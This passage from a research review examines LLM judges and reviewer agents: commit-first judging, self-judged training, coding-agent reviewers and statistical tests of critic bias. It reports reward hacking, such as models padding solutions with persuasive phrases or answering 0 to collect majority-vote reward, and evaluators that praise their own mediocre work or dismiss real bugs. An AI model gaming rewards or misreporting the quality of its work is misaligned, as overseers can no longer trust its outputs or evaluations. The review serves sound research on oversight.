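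Zhou attributes the whole difference to commitment, but the judges may also have had different amounts of space to reason. The standard judge had to reply with two scores and an explanation in at most 256 tokens. This model gets only a fifth of the problems right without reasoning, but 97% of the answers it committed to were right, so the commit-first judge almost certainly wrote out some working. If the recomputing judge kept the standard reply format, it may have had no space to do the same. The budgets certainly differed in the runs with Gemma, where the scoring judge had 256 tokens and the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048.

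On programming problems, where the judges could use many thousands of tokens, committing first helped less. Zhou had the judge select the best of 16 programs, without any training. Committing first reduced the gap between an 8B judge's approval of the chosen programs and their true pass rate from 0.378 to 0.227, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

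Zhou also used the blind version, which never sees the candidate, as the training reward. In three runs of two rounds each, the blind version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the model's maths accuracy stayed flat.

### What the bounds assume

There is a simple reason why committing first works when the judge can solve the problem. Let A be a wrong candidate and S the judge's own answer. The judge accepts only if S equals A, and in that case S is wrong too. So

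false-positive rate = P(S = A) ≤ P(S is wrong) = 1 − solving accuracy

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so the ceiling is 0.07. The measured rate was lower because two wrong answers to a maths problem are usually different numbers. Two wrong answers match more often on multiple-choice questions, and always match on yes/no questions.

A solving accuracy measured without showing the judge the candidate applies only if, for a given question, the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate. The accuracy must also be measured on the questions the generator got wrong, which are probably harder than average. This difference in difficulty hardly mattered in Zhou's experiment, where the generator failed 80% of the problems and the judge failed 7%. Even if the generator also failed every problem the judge failed, the ceiling would rise only to 0.07/0.80, or about 0.09. But if the generator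 were right 90% of the time, the 7% of problems the judge can't solve could all be among the 10% the generator gets wrong, and the ceiling would be 0.70.

Zhou acknowledges that the result assumes largely independent errors. The experiment probably favoured that assumption, because the judge could reason and the generator couldn't. Many of the generator's errors were presumably slips that writing out the steps would fix, rather than misconceptions it shared with the judge. By contrast, Jin and colleagues' medical-image models mostly repeated their errors on a second attempt.

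A second bound estimates how strongly the candidate influenced the recomputing judge. If Δ is the amount by which the false-positive rate exceeds the ceiling, then

I(S; A | question) ≥ 2Δ²

The left side is the mutual information between the judge's answer and the candidate. If the judge's answer didn't depend on the candidate, the false-positive rate couldn't exceed the ceiling, so any excess means the candidate shifted the probabilities of the judge's answers. Pinsker's inequality gives the minimum mutual information for a shift of that size. With Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, the minimum is 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits.

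This calculation treats each approval as a match between the candidate and the judge's own answer, but a judge that only returns a score may never have formed an answer. In that case, the 1.2 bits express how far the verdicts are from those of an independent solver and don't measure anything inside the model.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint, its largest trained model has 14 billion parameters, and its main results concern problems with one exact numerical answer. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the same rule on short Python programs with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. The experiment replaced training with a search that kept the two best-scoring programs from each batch of eight as the starting point for the next. Half of each score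 came from tests visible to the search and half from the judge. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. Under an ordinary scoring prompt, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another got a high score but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged intervals that didn't touch, so that 1–2 and 3–4 became 1–4. The judge identified the faulty line, described its effect accurately, and gave it as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, no program in either run both scored highly and failed the hidden tests.

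On a task about reading durations, such as hours and minutes, from text, the commit-first rule increased the number of wrong programs with high scores, from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75 in the two commit-first runs. The judge's own program accepted malformed input, so the search favoured programs with the same fault. In one commit-first run, the programs ended with a hidden-test score of 0.667, the same as the judge's program. The other run recovered to 0.958.

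Gozel argues that a developer can predict where the rule is safe by having the judge solve the task a few times and checking its solutions. Neither judge model in the study solved the duration task in three attempts, which fits the failure on that task. But Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task only once in three attempts, and commit-first judging still worked perfectly on it in both runs. The judge solved each task once per run and compared all 96 programs with that one solution. If its true success rate is one in three, the chance of a correct solution in both runs is one in nine. Either the two correct solutions were luck or three attempts are too few to estimate the rate. A developer who relies on this test should use more attempts and have the judge solve the task more than once before scoring.

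Gozel also examined the default judge prompts of eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Of 24 prompts for tasks with checkable answers, none required the judge to commit to its own answer first. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem step by step with the candidate answer in view, much like the one that left Zhou's false-positive rate at 0.719. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt through a copied typo. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and declares this as a competing interest, but has published the run records and tests so others can recompute the results.

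### Essays and designs

Open-ended tasks, such as essays, have no single answer to match. Zhou leaves them to future research and suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests instead. Gozel excludes subjective tasks from the count because it is unclear what committing to an answer would mean for them.

Having a judge write its own essay first and compare the candidate with it would probably work badly. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared judges that received different material. A reference answer helped on questions with one right answer. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the source article removed 82% of the precision gained from giving the judge the article. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, and the judge may have treated differences from the reference as faults. A judge that has just written its own essay could likewise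 fault a good essay for taking a different approach.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, gave judges their own answers as references on tasks that included maths, multiple-choice questions and writing. This raised the correlation between a model's ability to answer and its ability to judge by 0.35 on average. The verdicts evidently depended more on the judge's own answer, which helps when that answer is good and hurts when it is bad. Without these references, the judges were most lenient on writing, where the share of answers they accepted exceeded the share that were right by 23 to 36 percentage points, compared with 1 to 7 points on school maths. But the right answers for writing came from recorded human preferences, so these tasks differ from an ordinary essay, which has no set answer to match.

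It seems more promising to have the judge commit to smaller things before it sees the work. In the earlier invoice example, a judge could read the user's request and work out the correct total for a sample invoice before running the program. It would then have one number to compare with the program's output, as in school maths. A reviewer of a design could write down the required limits and likely failures before opening the document, and a judge of an essay could first establish the facts that the essay should get right.

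A rubric written in advance gives weaker protection. Pan and colleagues' judge had a fixed rubric, and its marks still rose above the human ones. The judge still has to read an essay to decide whether it shows depth of reflection, and a persuasive essay can influence that decision. The independence bound doesn't apply either, because the judge can accept an essay without any match. No experiment appears to have trained a model on essays or designs with a judge that commits to its criteria first.

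*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Google DeepMind's alignment team, takes another approach to work that can't be checked automatically. During training, two models argue against each other before a judge, which the team reports reduces reward hacking. Zhou's setup had no opponent to point out the flaw in a convincing answer.

### Where self-judged training has worked

Several groups have reported gains from self-judged training. In the best-known early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B for three rounds on preferences it had produced itself. The trained model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that ranks models on their answers to everyday instructions. But AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model, and Zhou's wrong answers fooled judges that had no part in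 the training. A higher ranking could therefore reflect better answers, more persuasive ones, or both.

*RLSR* (2025) reports that self-judging can approach the effectiveness of formal verification on number puzzles and integration problems. In both, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A judge can redo the arithmetic or differentiate the proposed integral, so it can test the answer reliably without relying on how convincing it looks.

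Rentschler and Roberts (2026) provide the closest comparison with Zhou in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They also used GSM8K and a model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Base. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the model's estimated probability that the reply to "Is the answer correct?" would be yes. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a comparison run that rewarded solutions for matching known answers.

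The results probably differ mainly because this model could write out its reasoning. It could get more reward by solving more problems, and training evidently reinforced this at first. Zhou's model had almost no way to improve, since even a reward for right answers raised its accuracy by only 0.03. The result doesn't prove that the model's verdicts were very informative, though. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy can also rise with spurious rewards, or because the test problems were in the training data.

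When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. At 90% accuracy, the judge–truth gap can be at most 0.10, but this limit rises as accuracy falls, so it offers no protection over a long run. Averaging the verdicts of four models from different developers made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

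Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented this failure by putting the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the questions and declined only slightly at 1%. One likely reason is that training compares several solutions to the same question. Once the evaluator approves everything, solutions to a question without a known answer earn nearly equal rewards, so those questions have little influence on training. On a question with a known answer, the rewards for right and wrong solutions still differ widely. This remedy is available only where someone can supply trusted answers.

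Other methods replace the verdict with a vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes one in which the model answers each question many times and earns a reward for every answer that matches the majority. As in commit-first judging, an answer is accepted only if it matches one produced separately. But training changes all the answers together, so the model can earn the reward by always giving the same one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that learned to answer 0 to every science question. In one case its reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

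These collapses depend on the training setup. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that majority-vote training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. *Co-rewarding* (2025) kept training stable by using the majority vote on a rephrased question to reward answers to the original, and vice versa, so a model gains less by merely repeating itself on one wording. Zhou's test of the commit-first reward ran for only two rounds of 128 questions each, so it doesn't show whether that reward would remain safe in much longer training, especially if the judge's weights changed along with the generator's.

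*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which reports the most favourable recent result, avoids training the judge on its own verdicts. It trains three models together, one to set tasks, one to solve them and one to judge the solutions. The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them. In some pairs, the solver's answer ranks above one from the task-setting model, which has not been trained to solve the tasks. In others, an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

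J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than competing methods on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on tasks without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the competing methods declined after two. Assembled answers only tend to be better than direct ones, so the ordering of a pair can be wrong, but the judge's errors don't determine the labels. Chu and colleagues also started with a separate, ready-made reward model as the judge instead of a copy of the generator, so the system already contained preferences that the solver hadn't supplied.

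## Reviewers in working agent systems: a separate context or a different model

Companies that build coding agents now run critics on ordinary work, where nobody has planted errors or knows the right answer in advance. Cognition and Anthropic have each described a system that separates the reviewer from the agent that writes the code, but the systems differ in what the reviewer and the coding agent may share.

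### Cognition's reviewer starts from the diff

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and a second agent, Devin Review, that checks pull requests (proposed code changes). Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents*, the company's April 2026 account, that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes. About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors, missing edge cases and security holes. The two agents often go through several rounds before a person sees the code.

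Yan reports that this works best when the agents share no context beforehand. The reviewer gets the diff, meaning the lines that changed, and looks up whatever else it needs in the code. Yan gives three reasons:

- Without the specification, the reviewer has to reason backward from the code, so it can question things the coding agent accepted. If a user asked for an insecure design, the coding agent may simply have built it.
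- A coding agent that has worked for hours has a very long context, which brings on context rot. The reviewer starts with a short one.
- A model has no ego to protect. Any bias the two agents share must come from training, which Yan assumes is of high quality.

The third reason is the weakest, because Jin et al. and Lu et al. found a shared bias even in fresh sessions. Khullar et al.'s results support reviewing in a clean context, but Song found in a controlled comparison that this had no reliable advantage over a single review in the same session.

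Some evidence suggests that extra material can distract a reviewer. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models' comments with those that human engineers had made on the same pull requests. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 15 to 31% of the issues the engineers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added details of the surrounding code, and worse again when he added outlines of the tests. However, the prompts ranged only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so this isn't the decline that Yan expects after hours of work. The added text was also code rather than conversation. The result is still a reason to select a reviewer's material carefully, whatever its length.

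Yan publishes no controlled comparison of reviewers with and without shared context. A reviewer that had read the whole session might also have found two bugs per pull request. Yan also doesn't report how many false alarms there were or who decided which bugs were severe.

Cognition uses the conversation only after the review. The findings go back to Devin, which still has the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions in its context. It then chooses which findings to act on. Yan considers this step essential, because without it the agents can loop endlessly, override the user or do work nobody asked for. The order resembles commit-first judging, since the reviewer settles its findings before the generator's context can influence them.

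The drawback is that the agent under review decides which criticisms to accept, with its own reasoning still in its context. Kumaran and colleagues found that models stick to answers they can see are their own. A valid finding can also be lost when agents discuss it. In one case from *Adversarial Review*, a critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic conceded. The researchers then changed the prompts to require agents to support or refute a disputed finding with specific code. The score for agreement with human reviewers' comments rose from 0.457, the lowest of the designs they tested, to 0.533, the highest. A coding agent that had to cite an instruction or a line of code before dismissing a finding might likewise lose fewer valid findings.

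When a small, fast model does the work and can ask a larger one for advice, Cognition does the opposite. It gives the adviser a copy of the full context, because a partial extract could leave it poorly informed. Even the full context may lack something, such as a file the smaller model never opened, and the adviser then tends to guess. Cognition therefore instructs the adviser to have the smaller model read the file and ask again.

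The difference makes sense, because an adviser needs to know what the other model has already tried, while a reviewer can read the finished code. But an adviser with the full context may also adopt the first model's misunderstandings. Yan reports that the small model was too weak to know when to ask for help, and that the arrangement worked better with Claude and GPT models together. He attributes those gains to the models' different strengths, such as debugging or writing tests, but gives no figures.

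### What a reviewer can't see in a diff

Devin can discard the reviewer's mistaken findings, but this doesn't help with bugs the reviewer missed. Many bugs come from changes the coding agent should have made but didn't, and a reviewer that sees only the diff can miss them.

Guo, Gu and colleagues examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix real issues in Python projects (*Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, 2026). Hidden tests rejected 101 of them, and 76 of those failures were omissions. In one, the issue required Django, a web framework, to reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of query. The patch, which came with a new test, checked whether the value was in the pair (True, False). This looked right, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through.

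On nine omissions, Llama-3.1-8B accepted every patch when it saw only the patch, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. Even with the full record of the agent's work, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of omissions. Guo and colleagues define the reviewer's task as judging a patch against its issue, so these reviewers may also have had the issue text. If so, a reviewer without the issue text would probably do even worse, as Farrag's design reviewers did without the conversation.

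Telling the reviewer exactly what was missing raised GPT-4.1's detection rate from 53% to 100% and Llama's from 7% to 100% on 15 patches from which the experimenters had removed one branch of the logic. The experimenters knew what was missing because they had removed it. For real patches, they instead organised the changed code, the requirements and a list of possible omissions for the reviewer, without checking any of it. GPT-4.1 then caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches.

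Test results helped reviewers more than suspicions did. When Guo and colleagues supplied the outcome of the official tests, two of six reviewers correctly classified all 122 patches in a held-out set. That is an upper limit, because a developer reviewing new work has no official tests. As a practical substitute, the researchers combined automatic code checks with newly generated tests, keeping only the tests that the original code failed. This combination caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. A reviewer therefore needs both the requirements and a way to check whether the code meets them.

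### Anthropic's evaluator uses the application

In March 2026, Anthropic described an evaluator that has both. The company had found that agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when it was plainly mediocre. It concluded that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

Anthropic first tried this on web page design. The generator and the evaluator received the same four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The evaluator also received examples of scored designs. It used a tool called Playwright to operate each page in a browser, scored the page and wrote a critique, which the generator used to revise the page. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours.

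Even before the evaluator had given any feedback, the shared criteria made the first designs better than those from a generator that wasn't given them. A phrase about "museum quality" had the side effect of making the designs look more alike. Scores generally rose over the rounds, but the engineer running the experiment often preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one. Pan and colleagues saw something similar in their essay loop.

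For whole applications, Anthropic added a planner, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification. The generator then built one feature at a time. Before coding each one, it proposed what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. One of these agreements had 27 criteria for a single part of a game editor. The agents communicated through files. When the generator finished, the evaluator clicked through the running application like a user and checked the database and the program's interfaces. If any mark fell below a fixed threshold, the feature failed.

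The contract applies the idea that a judge should commit to something before it sees the work. The generator can't later persuade the evaluator that a missing function was never part of the job. But if both agents misread the request while drafting the contract, the evaluator will test for the wrong thing, as Apodex's verifier would with a mistaken constraint. Anthropic worried about the same kind of error in the specification, so it told the planner to leave out technical details.

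Separation alone didn't produce a good evaluator. In early runs, Claude found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Over several rounds, the engineer read the evaluator's logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt until the grading seemed reasonable. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

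Anthropic compared the full system with a single agent by asking each to build a retro video game maker. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a working game with rough edges, and cost over 20 times as much. The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the planner had also expanded one sentence into a specification with 16 features. It also covered only one request, and the person who built the system judged the results.

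When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the feature-by-feature contracts and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. A music production program built this way took about four hours and cost about $124. The evaluator still caught important gaps, such as a recording button that didn't record and clips that the user couldn't drag along the timeline. But Anthropic found the evaluator an unnecessary expense on tasks that the newer model could do reliably alone.

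### Reviewers from the same family and another one

In Anthropic's system, Claude judges Claude's work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested whether a different model does better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Gemini itself, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B then each reviewed the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once using the critique.

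| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | Right answers rejected, out of 52 | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini (self-review) | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review detected the most errors but also rejected 35% of the right answers. Its six-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.146), while the 12-point gain from review by gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, was significant (p = 0.0005). The experiment establishes that gpt-oss-20b rejected far fewer right answers, but not that it was the better reviewer overall, because the two final accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.238).

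When Gemini reviewed its own answers, the reviewer rejected 18 correct ones. Gemini kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong answers. In one of those three, the reviewer cited an irrelevant theorem about circles, and Gemini changed the correct answer, 17, to 7. If Gemini had followed the reviewer and gotten all 18 wrong, final accuracy would have fallen to 43%.

Changing the model did not simply add independence in these results. The reviewer from another family, gpt-oss-20b, accepted 44% of the wrong answers and rejected 2% of the right ones, so its mistakes were heavily concentrated where Gemini had failed. Self-review accepted only 15% of the wrong answers. If a developer had discarded every rejected solution, 83% of those accepted by self-review would have been right, compared with 71% of those accepted by gpt-oss-20b. In the loop, gpt-oss-20b did better because the loop acts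 on rejections, and the model's rejections were nearly always justified.

Other differences between the reviewers may matter more than model family. Llama, like gpt-oss-20b, belongs to a different family, but its reviews doubled token use without changing any answers. Review by gpt-oss-20b added 2,844 tokens per problem, while self-review added 1,539 despite triggering twice as many revisions, so gpt-oss-20b evidently wrote much more per review. Tanveer also counted 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews as approvals because a usage limit had cut them off, which lowered its detection rate and may have hidden some false alarms. All the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could have made sound work look incomplete.

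### Finding an error and repairing it

Even with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, Gemini repaired fewer than half of the wrong answers that the reviewer had rejected. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) measured detection and repair separately. Five models answered questions, then received an earlier answer and decided whether to change it. In one task, they chose which of four explanations matched a given answer to a maths problem.

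On that task, the models changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could evidently detect some of their errors. But their accuracy hardly changed, going from 80.1% to 78.7% for GPT-4o and from 94.8% to 95.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Human workers using the same procedure improved from 83% to 88%. Revision didn't help two newer models either. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%.

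A model can detect errors well without improving its score. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then changes 20% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, making it ten times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If it corrects a third of the four wrong answers it changes, it gains about 1.3 correct answers on average. But it loses 1.6 by changing right answers to wrong ones, so its score falls slightly.

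Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its answer was right, so the models no longer had to detect their own errors. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers, but Llama-3.1-405B corrected only 16.8% of its wrong ones, GPT-4o 33.4% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three options would be right 33.3% of the time, so most of these models gained little from knowing they were wrong. A reviewer that locates the error or shows a failed test should help more than one that only says the answer is wrong.

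Revision didn't work even though the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another annotator. A second model gave limited help. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could see each other's answers while revising, only the weaker model improved, and only in the first round, even though the two made different errors on about 30% of the questions.

The most recent test of cross-provider review on code found no improvement. Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, had GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 write patches for 12 real software issues. The other company's model reviewed each patch, and the original model decided what to change. Hidden tests then checked the patches from before and after the review. Of 48 planned runs, 40 finished. Four patches passed both times, and 36 failed both times.

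This is weaker evidence against review than it seems. For nine of the 12 issues, the models received only the title, and all 30 finished runs failed. A reviewer can't find a missing requirement it was never told about. For the other three issues, the models received some of the text. Four of the ten finished runs on those issues passed from the start, leaving six failures that a review had a reasonable chance of repairing. Even if those six runs were independent, zero repairs would be compatible with a true repair rate of up to about 39%. The reviewer also had one turn and no tools, so it couldn't run the code as Anthropic's evaluator does. And since Shakhabov recorded only whether the tests passed, the results would not show a useful finding that the author rejected.

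### How different another developer's model is

Choosing a reviewer from another company does less to avoid shared errors than one might expect. In their comparison of 71 models, Kim and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for accuracy, coming from the same company raised the rate at which two models chose the same wrong option by only about two percentage points. On another leaderboard, with 349 open models, that rate was 42% on average, compared with 13% expected by chance. There, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

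Models from different companies can also behave almost identically. A model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

They also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others, which is close to commit-first judging. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched its own mistakes counted as right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

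Judges that give a direct verdict have a related problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the study adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). The effect also appeared between models from different families, so excluding relatives of the generator removes only part of it. The study found a correlation, and it measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, so the effect on reviews of long code may differ in size.

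Those models are older, but Hossain and colleagues measured a high error correlation among three recent judges, which suggests that the problem persists. Training can make it worse, since judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers from Zhou's self-trained model.

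## Testing whether shared context has degraded a critic

Results from other models give only a rough idea of how shared context affects a particular critic. A developer can test the critic directly on a few hundred outputs if they have a way to tell which are wrong.

### A paired test

The outputs should come from the system under test, since Khullar and colleagues' monitor looked almost perfect on patches from another model. They should also be recent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of verifiers in reinforcement learning, concludes that a verifier's errors shift as the model it judges improves. The test then has four steps:

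1. Sort the outputs into right and wrong with a check that the evaluator never sees, such as hidden tests.
2. Have the evaluator judge every output in a fresh session.
3. Have it judge every output again with one piece of shared material added, such as the generator's reasoning trace. Keep the model, the instructions and the pass mark the same.
4. Count the wrong outputs that the evaluator rejected in one condition and accepted in the other.

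Sharing a whole session gives the critic drafts, scores, reasoning and a longer context at once, so a tester couldn't tell which of them changed its verdicts. Unrelated text of the same length is a useful control for the effect of length.

Suppose that 200 of the outputs are wrong, and the evaluator's verdicts on them are as follows:

| | Rejected in the shared context | Accepted in the shared context |
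|---|---|---|
| Rejected in the fresh context | 90 | 40 |
| Accepted in the fresh context | 10 | 60 |

The 150 outputs that got the same verdict twice don't help to decide which context is better. If the shared material made no difference, the other 50 would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With b outputs rejected only in the fresh context and c only in the shared one, the statistic is

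χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and chance would produce a value of 18 or more in only about 2 of 100,000 tests. The statistic does not measure the size of the effect, which here is a rise in the false-positive rate from 35% to 50%. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same formula to compare prompts and also reports the ratio b/c, which would be 4 in this example.

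The formula is an approximation, so it can put a result on the wrong side of the significance threshold. For one pair of models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), it gave a p-value of 0.049, while an exact calculation gave 0.054. The exact version is safer when there are few disagreements, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it whenever there are fewer than 25. The test also assumes that the outputs are independent, so it doesn't suit a sample that includes ten patches for the same issue. Jin and colleagues handled repeated questions by fitting a regression with a separate baseline for each question.

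### What an average score conceals

The right outputs need the same test. Suppose there are also 200 of them, and the evaluator accepts 170 in the fresh context and 140 in the shared one. Adding the wrong outputs it accepts gives 170 + 70 = 240 approvals in the fresh context and 140 + 100 = 240 in the shared one, a pass rate of 60% both times. But the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs has fallen from 50 percentage points to 20, so an approval is now much weaker evidence that an output is right.

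A poor judge can still produce an average that is exactly right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 75% of the answers are right, the expected pass rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, which matches the true accuracy. The judge's average is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

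Looking only at wrong outputs has the opposite weakness, because an evaluator that simply became stricter would appear to have improved.

### Repeated runs

A judge can change its verdict even when its input stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical comparisons, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped about 5% of the time overall, and about 40% of the time on items where its verdict ever changed. Across judges, the overall rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At temperature 1, both judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) flipped about 14% of their verdicts.

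Random flips should favour neither context on average, but they make a real effect harder to see. In the example above, the ten outputs rejected only in the shared context might all be random flips. Comparing two runs of the fresh condition shows how many disagreements repetition alone produces. Alternating the two conditions is also sensible, because a whole run can be unusual, as Song's first one apparently was.

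Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. Five runs on 200 outputs don't provide 1,000 independent outputs, so counting every run separately could multiply both b and c by five and raise the statistic from 18 to 90 without adding evidence about other outputs. A simple remedy is to take the majority verdict for each output in each condition and apply the test to those verdicts.

Running a judge repeatedly doesn't remove an error it makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of 15 judges on one benchmark, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It still changed its verdict on 18.9% of the items when the two answers swapped places.

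### Judges that see other agents' answers

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) compared ratings with and without shared material. Four small open-weight models answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, which cover common misconceptions, academic subjects and science. They answered again after reading responses attributed to six named people. These responses were all correct, all wrong, or evenly split.

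The same four models then rated the revised answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness. In the blind condition they saw the question and the answer, and in the informed condition they also saw the six responses. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini rated only the answers to TruthfulQA, the benchmark of misconceptions.

The responses changed the answers, so the comparison has to hold each answer fixed. A separate classifier estimated the probability that an answer supported the wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, this probability averaged 14.2% when a model simply answered again, 32.6% after six wrong responses and 9.0% after six correct ones.

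Ratings of identical answers changed too. Guerra and colleagues described a judge's tendency to give a high rating as

μ = α(θ − β) + γd

where θ is the estimated quality of the answer, α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad, and β is its severity. The last term applies only in the informed condition, where d is +1 if the six responses were all correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if they were all wrong. In this type of model, e^γ is the factor by which correct responses multiply the odds that a rating reaches any given level. The TruthfulQA results were:

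| Judge | γ | Odds of a high rating, all responses correct | Odds of a high rating, all responses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 | × 1.89 | × 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 | × 0.99 | × 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | × 0.91 | × 1.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | × 0.84 | × 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 | × 0.79 | × 1.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 | × 0.72 | × 1.39 |

Four of the six judges became more generous when the people around the answer were wrong, while Mistral became much harsher. The figures for the two OpenAI judges come from separate calculations, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. When Guerra and colleagues removed judges' ratings of their own model family, no open-weight judge's γ changed sign on any benchmark, so favouritism toward that family doesn't explain the pattern. The task also matters, since Qwen's γ was close to zero on TruthfulQA but +0.26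 and +0.46 on the other two benchmarks.

These results show that the ratings changed, but not that they got worse. The formula shifts right and wrong answers by the same amount, so γ can't measure any loss in the judge's ability to tell them apart. It also wouldn't detect a judge that became more generous whenever it saw any discussion, because the effects with correct and wrong responses would cancel. A paired test on answers known to be wrong would detect this.

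Guerra and colleagues checked the judges on each benchmark's own right and wrong answers. Without the answer key, the four open-weight judges gave the right answers 3.91 on average and the wrong ones 2.32. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, and the share of right answers that received a 4 or 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%. The judges also agreed poorly with each other without the key, scoring 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

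The paper recommends that evaluators' developers:

- report what each judge saw, and keep it comparable across the systems they compare;
- rate the same answers blind and informed;
- report each judge separately, since an average can hide shifts in opposite directions;
- test the judges on a small set of answers of known quality, and distrust the scale if they separate the good from the bad poorly.

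It also suggests that a judge could rate an answer blind first, then report whether the discussion changes its rating. The experiment used simulated, one-line responses, so a real debate between agents may affect judges differently.

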